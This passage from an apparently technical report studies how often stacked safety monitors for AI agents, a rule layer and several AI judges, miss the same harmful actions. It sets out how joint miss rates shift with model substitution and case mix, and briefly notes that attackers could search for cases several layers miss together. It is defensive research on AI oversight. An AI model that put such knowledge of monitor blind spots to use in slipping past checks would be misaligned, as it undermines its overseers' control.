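Yang found that changing the definition reversed five of the study's conclusions, each time in favor of the judge that escalated most. For example, GPT-5.5 seemed to stop 21 harmful actions that all three Anthropic judges had missed, but it had escalated 8 of those rather than stopping them. An operator should therefore decide what happens to escalated cases before ranking pairs.

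### How long a measurement stays valid

A joint miss rate describes two particular layers on a particular mix of cases, and the layers and the mix can both change without the operator noticing. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for all 112 batches of actions, but an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was the model name that Yang's software recorded with each response.

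The substitution was also uneven. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the harmful actions in the cloud-systems collection, but only 32% of those in the collection Yang's team used to tune the rules. The seven joint misses of the rules and Opus therefore come from two models that judged different mixes of cases. The rules are worth 1.85 equivalent independent layers with Opus 5 and 2.31 with Opus 4.8, but nobody can tell how much of that gap comes from the models and how much from the cases. Yang recommends recording the model name on every call. The older GPT-5.5 verdicts lack such records, so nobody can check them for substitutions.

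A known change of model version can also reorder the ranking. When Yang repeated the test with fixed model versions, Sonnet had 31 strict misses, the fewest of any layer, so the baseline interval would be 0–31 instead of 0–55. Yang's figures imply that the rules and this version of Sonnet had 3 to 5 misses in common, which gives a reduction of at least 84%. No other pair could exceed 77%, so the rules and Sonnet would move from a tie for third place to first.

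After one layer is updated, an operator can cheaply remeasure the joint miss rate by testing the new version on saved cases that the unchanged layer missed. If Opus changes and the rules don't, the new version has to judge only the 78 actions that the rules missed, which costs about $4. Measuring the updated layer's solo miss rate still requires a full test, which the operator needs if that layer might now be the best one.

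The mix of cases can change which pair ranks first, even if no layer changes. The rules and GPT-5.5 share 10 misses, 7 of them from the 87 harmful actions in the cloud collection. The rules and Opus share 7 misses, only 1 of them from that collection. The cloud collection makes up about 16% of Yang's harmful actions. If it made up less than about 8%, the rules and GPT-5.5 would have a lower joint miss rate than the rules and Opus, and would rank first. The 8% is rough because the counts are small, but an agent that never touches cloud systems could well need a different first measurement from one that manages servers all day.

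Attackers who learn how a stack of safeguards behaves can look for cases that several layers miss together, so the rate of joint misses on fixed test cases may understate how often a determined attacker would succeed.

### Predicted and actual reductions in NASA's challenges

Researchers seldom get to compare a predicted reduction in uncertainty with what better information delivered. NASA's Langley Research Center made this possible with a series of challenges for specialists in uncertainty. *The NASA Langley UQ Challenge* (Crespo, 2016) describes the first, in which eleven teams analyzed a model of a remotely piloted test aircraft. Each team could pick 4 of 17 poorly known inputs, and NASA would then supply tighter information about those four. The inputs were quantities such as control failures and time delays rather than overlaps between safeguards, but the teams faced the same kind of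 choice about what to measure.

The teams' rankings varied considerably because the teams used different measures of importance and different approximations, and each early choice affected later results. Rankings also differed depending on whether the output was the average of a performance score or the probability of failure. Crespo warns that getting better information might not narrow the range of results, and that a narrower range isn't necessarily better. Some teams ran too few simulations to notice an important group of outcomes, so they underestimated the average score.

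One team published both its predictions and its results. In *Uncertainty Reduction using Bayesian Inference and Sensitivity Analysis*, Sankararaman requested the inputs in stages and recalculated the ranking after each stage, as Crespo also recommends. The inputs are identified only by number.

| Inputs refined so far | Range for the average score | Total reduction | Range for the failure probability | Total reduction |
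|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02–1.11 | – | 0.09–0.70 | – |
| 1 | 0.05–0.22 | 84% | 0.20–0.60 | 34% |
| 1, 5 and 12 | 0.04–0.15 | 90% | 0.28–0.41 | 79% |
| 1, 2, 5 and 12 | 0.04–0.15 | 90% | 0.30–0.41 | 82% |

Before any refinement, Sankararaman attributed 42% of the variance in the average score and 35% of the variance in the failure probability to input 1. Refining that input narrowed the range of the average score by 84% and the range of the failure probability by 34%. Variance and width are different measures, so the predicted and actual percentages need not match, and although they nearly did for the failure probability, they were far apart for the average score. The ranking of inputs was a better guide than the percentages. Input 12 had the second-largest predicted effect on the failure probability, at 29%, and refining it together with input 5 removed another 44% of the original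 width.

For the last choice, Sankararaman picked input 2 to narrow the range for the average score, expecting little effect on the failure probability. Instead, the range for the average score stayed the same to two decimal places, while the range for the failure probability narrowed slightly.

The lower end of the average score's range also fell, from 0.05 to 0.04, when inputs 5 and 12 became better known. Exact bounds could not widen when inputs become better known. Sankararaman used the smallest and largest values from a simulation as the ends of each range, and these values change from one run to the next.

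For a later challenge in 2020, the teams had to request changes to individual limits, such as a lower maximum for one input. NASA told them it didn't know how far a limit would move. In *From inference to design*, Gray, Wimbush and colleagues (2021) therefore assumed that each request would halve an input's range, and calculated how much this would shrink the area between the bounds on the model's output.

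The four inputs gave eight possible requests. The predicted reduction was 14.1% for lowering the maximum of input 2, 13.8% for lowering the maximum of input 3, and 13.5% for raising the minimum of input 2. These are so close that a slightly different assumption about how far the limits would move could have changed their order. The worst request, raising the minimum of input 4, had a predicted reduction of only 1.3%, so the method was more useful for ruling out poor requests than for identifying the best one.

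Gray and colleagues made one request and report an obvious improvement in the model's output, but they give no figure to compare with the prediction. They later received three more refinements together with 100 new observations of the system, and the range for the original design's probability of failure narrowed from 0–0.99 to 0–0.70. Nobody can tell how much of that came from the refinements and how much from the observations. An operator who wants to check a pinching study against reality should write down the predicted reduction before each test, then recalculate the interval with that result alone before adding other new information.

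## When a narrower interval helps a decision

The rankings so far score each measurement by how much it narrows the risk interval. This score is the same whether a measurement lowers the upper end or raises the lower end by a given amount, and it is higher for a narrower interval even if the operator would act the same way with a wide one. Whether width is the right thing to reduce depends on what the operator has to decide.

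### Other measures of uncertainty

In the earlier example of an AI agent that tries to leak data, layers A and B check emails while C and D check uploads. If each layer misses 10% of cases, the risk is between 0% and 20%. The table shows what the operator would know after measuring how often A and B both miss.

| A and B both miss | Risk interval | Width (points) | Upper end | Upper end divided by lower end |
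|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet measured | 0%–20% | 20 | 20% | Undefined |
| 0% | 0%–10% | 10 | 10% | Undefined |
| 1% (independence) | 1%–11% | 10 | 11% | 11 |
| 5% | 5%–15% | 10 | 15% | 3 |
| 10% | 10%–20% | 10 | 20% | 2 |

All four results are equally good if judged by the width of the interval. The upper end falls by half if A and B never miss the same case, but it doesn't move if their misses overlap completely. The opposite result is better if judged by the ratio of the upper end to the lower end, because with an overlap of 10% the operator knows the risk to within a factor of two.

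A ratio of the upper end to the lower end makes sense when risks differ by factors of ten, but it is undefined when the lower end is zero, as it is in most stacks before any joint test. If an operator is willing to assume that the layers miss together at least as often as they would if they were independent, they can raise the baseline's lower end to 1%, which gives a ratio of 20.

The area between p-box curves gives the same ranking as width here. If 100 unrelated harmful cases arrive each month, the area between the bounds on the number that get through falls from 20 cases to 10 after the measurement, whatever the result.

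Ferson and Tucker conclude that no single measure suits every use, because each one ignores something. The area is zero for every precise distribution, so it can't distinguish a constant from a quantity that varies widely. The range from the smallest to the largest possible value is the same for two distributions with the same extremes, even if one almost never reaches them. Variance is often a poor guide to the chance of exceeding a threshold, which is usually what risk analysts care about. Ferson and Tucker still consider a single number sound if the analyst knows what it leaves out.

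Some researchers prefer entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. When the evidence allows many distributions, an analyst can use the largest entropy among them. In the baseline, the chance that the next harmful case leaks data is at most 20%, so the largest entropy is 0.72 bits. It falls to 0.50 bits if A and B both miss 1% of cases and stays at 0.72 if they both miss 10%. Entropy rises with risk up to 50%, so below that level this measure ranks results in the same order as the upper end.

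Entropy can also fail to show the benefit of a measurement. In Ferson and Tucker's addition example, one quantity follows a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown average. Its entropy is 2.047 bits whatever the average is, so an analyst who ranked studies by entropy would see no benefit in learning the average.

Hall (2006), in *Uncertainty-based sensitivity indices for imprecise probability distributions*, explores three ways to measure uncertainty when the evidence fits more than one probability distribution. One is relative entropy, which Ferson and Tucker describe as a distance between the distribution of the model's output and that of each input. In general, relative entropy is the average number of extra bits needed to record outcomes with a code designed for the wrong distribution.

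Another approach extends the usual division of variance among inputs. Hall presented it at a 2004 conference, and the papers are collected in *Sensitivity Analysis of Model Output* (Hanson and Hemez, 2005). It is illustrated with a weight vibrating on a spring, where some inputs are known only as ranges. The weight's mass accounts for 0% to 7% of the variance in the output, the spring's stiffness for 18% to 76%, and the frequency of the vibration for 19% to 70%. An analyst can rule out studying the mass first but can't choose between the other two.

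### Comparing the interval with a limit

The choice of measure matters less when the operator has a risk limit. Aughenbaugh and Paredis (2007), in *Probability Bounds Analysis as a general approach to sensitivity analysis*, separate two questions that engineers often combine: whether better information could change a decision, and which information to collect first. The system passes if the whole risk interval lies below the limit and fails if the whole interval lies above it. The operator needs more information only when the limit falls inside the interval.

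Yang's stack of a rule layer and four AI judges shows how much the limit matters. The last column gives the top of a 95% confidence interval for the rate that sets the upper end.

| Measured so far | Upper end on the 560 actions | Upper end with sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Solo miss rates only | 9.8% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 4.8% | 6.9% |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| Rules and Opus | 1.25% | 2.6% |

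With a limit of 10%, the stack already passes on these actions without a joint measurement. An operator who wants 95% confidence about new actions needs further measurement, because the best layer's miss rate could be as high as 12.6%.

If the limit is 5%, measuring either the rules with Opus or GPT-5.5 with Opus is enough to decide whether the safeguards meet it, based on the observed rates. Measuring the first pair narrows the interval by 87% and the second by 51%, but the extra narrowing doesn't help with this decision, so the operator should choose the cheaper test. Allowing for sampling error changes that choice, because only the pair with the rules then stays below 5%.

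If the limit is 2%, the joint miss rate of GPT-5.5 and Opus is no longer low enough to settle the decision. The rules and Opus together miss 1.25% of harmful cases, which is low enough, and the rules and GPT-5.5 together fall just under the limit. After allowing for sampling error, though, neither pair's rate is clearly below 2%. If the rules and Opus kept missing 1.25% of cases together, the operator would need about 1,400 harmful cases to show that their joint rate is below 2%. Running the other three judges on the seven actions that both missed would take much less work. Two of those actions got past all five layers, which is consistent with a miss rate of at most about 1.3% for the five layers combined.

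Raising the lower end of an interval can also help a decision, because it can show that more actions get through than a limit allows. For the three judges GPT-5.5, Opus and Sonnet, the two best pairwise tests show that between 19 and 27 actions get through, or 3.4% to 4.8%. The three judges together therefore fail a 2% limit on these actions. They would probably fail it on new actions too, but this is less certain because a rough allowance for sampling error puts the lower end at about 1.3%. Ranking tests by the upper end alone would have left out the test of Opus with Sonnet, which raised only the lower end.

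Before testing anything, an operator can work out how low φ must be for the five-layer stack to meet a 5% limit. It must be at most 0.32 if the operator measures the rules with Opus, or 0.42 if the operator measures GPT-5.5 with Opus. Given the earlier range of 0 to 0.2 for the rules with a judge, the first test is sure to show that the stack passes, apart from sampling error. The second test might not, because the range for two judges is 0.3 to 0.6.

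Testing one uncertainty at a time against a limit can give false reassurance. Aughenbaugh and Paredis compare two options that depend on two uncertain quantities. When they vary one quantity and hold the other at its best guess, the second option is always better, by 1 to 16 units. When they vary both, the second option ranges from 18 units better to 1 unit worse.

The same thing happens with the three judges. If any one pair overlaps completely and the third judge is independent of that pair, at most 10 or 11 of the 560 actions (1.9%) get past all three. The stack therefore appears to meet a 2% limit when any one pair is checked on its own, but at least 19 actions got through.

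Bounds that are wider than necessary cause the opposite error. Aughenbaugh and Paredis point out that such bounds can raise false alarms, though they never hide a real problem if the inputs are right. In the earlier tank example, suppose the limit is 150 ruptures per million uses. The exact upper end of 135 is within the limit, but the loose upper end of 195 is not, so an engineer who relied on the loose one would make a measurement that the decision didn't require.

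### What a measurement is worth

Under a limit, a system just above it counts as a failure and one just below it counts as a success. If the operator can also assign a loss to harm and to the alternatives, they can calculate the value of information, which is how much they expect their decision to improve if they learn something first. De Neufville's *Information Collection* defines it as the expected value after a test minus the expected value without it.

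For example, a company has two layers that each miss 10% of harmful actions. It expects 1,000 harmful actions a year, and each one that gets through costs $1,000. The company can launch with these two layers or pay $24,000 for human review, which we assume stops every harmful action. It considers joint miss rates of 1% and 5% equally likely.

| Plan | Cost if the rate is 1% | Cost if the rate is 5% | Average |
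|---|---|---|---|
| Launch without review | $10,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| Pay for review | $24,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Learn the rate, then choose | $10,000 | $24,000 | $17,000 |

Without a test, the company should pay for review. Learning the rate first saves $7,000 on average, so a perfect test is worth up to that amount.

The company would launch without review at either rate if review cost $60,000, and would buy it at either rate if it cost $8,000. In both cases the test would still narrow the risk interval to a single value, but it would be worth nothing because no result could change the decision.

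De Neufville also stresses that test results are samples rather than proof. Suppose the company runs both layers on 100 harmful cases. Its best policy is to launch without review after two or fewer joint misses and to pay for review after three or more. If the true joint-miss rate is 5%, the test will find two or fewer joint misses about 12% of the time, and the company will wrongly launch without review. Allowing for such errors, the test is worth about $4,900.

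### When the probabilities are uncertain too

The company might have no good reason to call the two rates equally likely. *Computational Methods for Decision Making Based on Imprecise Information* notes that traditional decision analysis assumes precise probabilities and argues that this assumption is often invalid in engineering design. If the company can say only that the chance of the higher rate is between 20% and 70%, the expected cost of each plan becomes an interval, and the choice of plan can depend on the decision rule.

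The table adds two more plans. One runs the same two layers on a more expensive server, which costs $2,000 extra and has no other effect. The other spends $13,000 on reviewing a random half of the actions, which halves the harm.

| Plan | Expected cost at a 20% chance | Expected cost at a 70% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Launch without review | $18,000 | $38,000 |
| Launch on the expensive server | $20,000 | $40,000 |
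| Review half | $22,000 | $32,000 |
| Review everything | $24,000 | $24,000 |

*Eliminating Design Alternatives Based on Imprecise Information* (Rekuc, Aughenbaugh and colleagues, 2006) describes rules for discarding options in this situation. One of them, interval dominance, discards a plan only if its lowest expected cost is above another plan's highest. This rule keeps all four plans, because none has a lowest expected cost above $24,000.

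This rule is inefficient when the same unknown affects every plan. Rekuc and colleagues give the example of machines that must all work at the same uncertain temperature, so engineers should compare them at equal temperatures. A rule called maximality compares plans this way, discarding one if another is better at every allowed probability. It removes the expensive server, which always costs $2,000 more than the first plan.

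E-admissibility is stricter and keeps only plans that are best at some allowed probability. Launching without review is best when the chance of the higher rate is below 35%, and full review is best above that. Reviewing half is never best, so it is not E-admissible. A company that wanted the lowest worst-case expected cost would choose full review.

The value of a test also becomes a range, which depends on what the company would do without the test. Learning the rate would save between $5,200 and $18,200 on average if the company would otherwise launch without review, and between $4,200 and $11,200 if it would otherwise review everything. A perfect test that costs less than $4,200 is therefore worth buying in either case. *Applying Information Economics and Imprecise Probabilities to Data Collection in Design* similarly uses imprecise probabilities to calculate bounds on the value of information.

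### When nobody has fixed the limit

A company often tests its safeguards before it knows who will use the system or how much risk they will accept. *A Comparison of Information Management using Imprecise Probabilities and Precise Bayesian Updating* (Aughenbaugh and Herrmann, 2008) treats the value of information as the ideal measure, but argues that engineers also need measures that don't depend on a particular decision, because models of value and cost may not exist early in a design.

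If the future limit is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range that includes the whole risk interval, the chance that it falls inside the interval and leaves the case undecided is proportional to the interval's width. Reducing the width by 87% therefore reduces that chance by 87%.

The argument is weaker if the limit is uncertain by factors of ten. Suppose it lies between 0.1% and 10%, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that it is as likely to be below 1% as above it. For the five-layer stack, the limit would almost certainly fall inside the baseline interval. Measuring the rules and Opus together would reduce that chance to 55%, and measuring GPT-5.5 and Opus together would reduce it to 84%. The order of the two pairs stays the same, but both tests are much less useful than the reductions in interval width suggest.

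Even without a limit, planners have to decide how to treat uncertain test results. Aughenbaugh and Herrmann study a system that works only if component A and at least one of B and C work. They assume the components fail independently and measure uncertainty by the variance of the estimated failure probability. This variance starts at 0.0203.

| Tests | Lowest variance afterward | Highest variance afterward |
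|---|---|---|
| 12 of A | 0.0110 | 0.0151 |
| 6 of A and 6 of B | 0.0059 | 0.0181 |
| 12 of C | 0.0131 | 0.0291 |

A cautious planner would test only A, which has the best worst case, while one hoping for the largest improvement would divide the tests between A and B. Testing C could leave the planner less certain, because if C failed often, the system would depend more on B, which the planner knows little about.

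Once a company has fixed its limit and its options, it has little reason to keep ranking measurements by how much they narrow the interval. It can instead use the value of information to judge whether any test is worth its price, which it can't judge from a percentage reduction in width. If the company has a limit but no credible costs, it can rank tests by how likely they are to move the whole interval to one side of the limit.

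### Other uses of the same money

Dominitz and Manski (2017), in *More Data or Better Data*, study how to divide a fixed budget between different ways of collecting data, and they recommend specifying the decision problem first. The same advice applies to an operator deciding whether to measure a dependence, measure a solo miss rate more precisely or add another layer.

Measuring solo miss rates more precisely rarely helps as much as a joint test. In the five-layer stack, testing GPT-5.5 on 5,600 harmful actions instead of 560 would lower the upper end of the stack's possible miss rate, including sampling error, from 12.6% to about 10.6%, if GPT-5.5 kept missing the same share. Testing the rules and Opus together on the original 560 lowers it to 2.6%. GPT-5.5's observed miss rate of 9.8% is so close to a 10% limit that the operator would need more than 100,000 harmful actions to show, from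 that rate alone, that the stack meets the limit.

Adding a layer can reduce the actual risk, which measurement can't do. The three judges that fail a 2% limit would still fail it however precisely the operator measured them. If one objection is enough to block an action, adding the rules would let at most 7 of the 560 actions through, because the rules and Opus jointly missed only 7.

But without that joint count, the operator couldn't show that the new layer had helped. The rules alone missed more actions than GPT-5.5 did, so the solo miss rates would leave the upper end of the interval at 9.8%. A test happens once, but the new layer may block harmless actions for as long as it runs.

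The company choosing between launch and review can compare the two uses of its money directly. Suppose a perfect test of its two layers costs $3,000, which brings the average total cost to $20,000. It could instead spend $6,000 on a third layer and launch without review. If the third layer misses a share s of the actions that get past the other two, whatever their joint miss rate, the average total cost is

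$6,000 + s × $30,000

The third layer is the better purchase if s is below about 47%. Yang's data suggest that a rule layer could meet this condition more easily than another judge. On the actions that all three Anthropic judges missed, s was 12.5% for the rules and 59% for GPT-5.5. But the rules missed 77% of the risky code snippets from another team, so they would probably be a poor purchase for that kind of harm. Before paying to deploy a candidate layer, the company can estimate s for its own system by running the layer on harmful cases that the existing layers missed.
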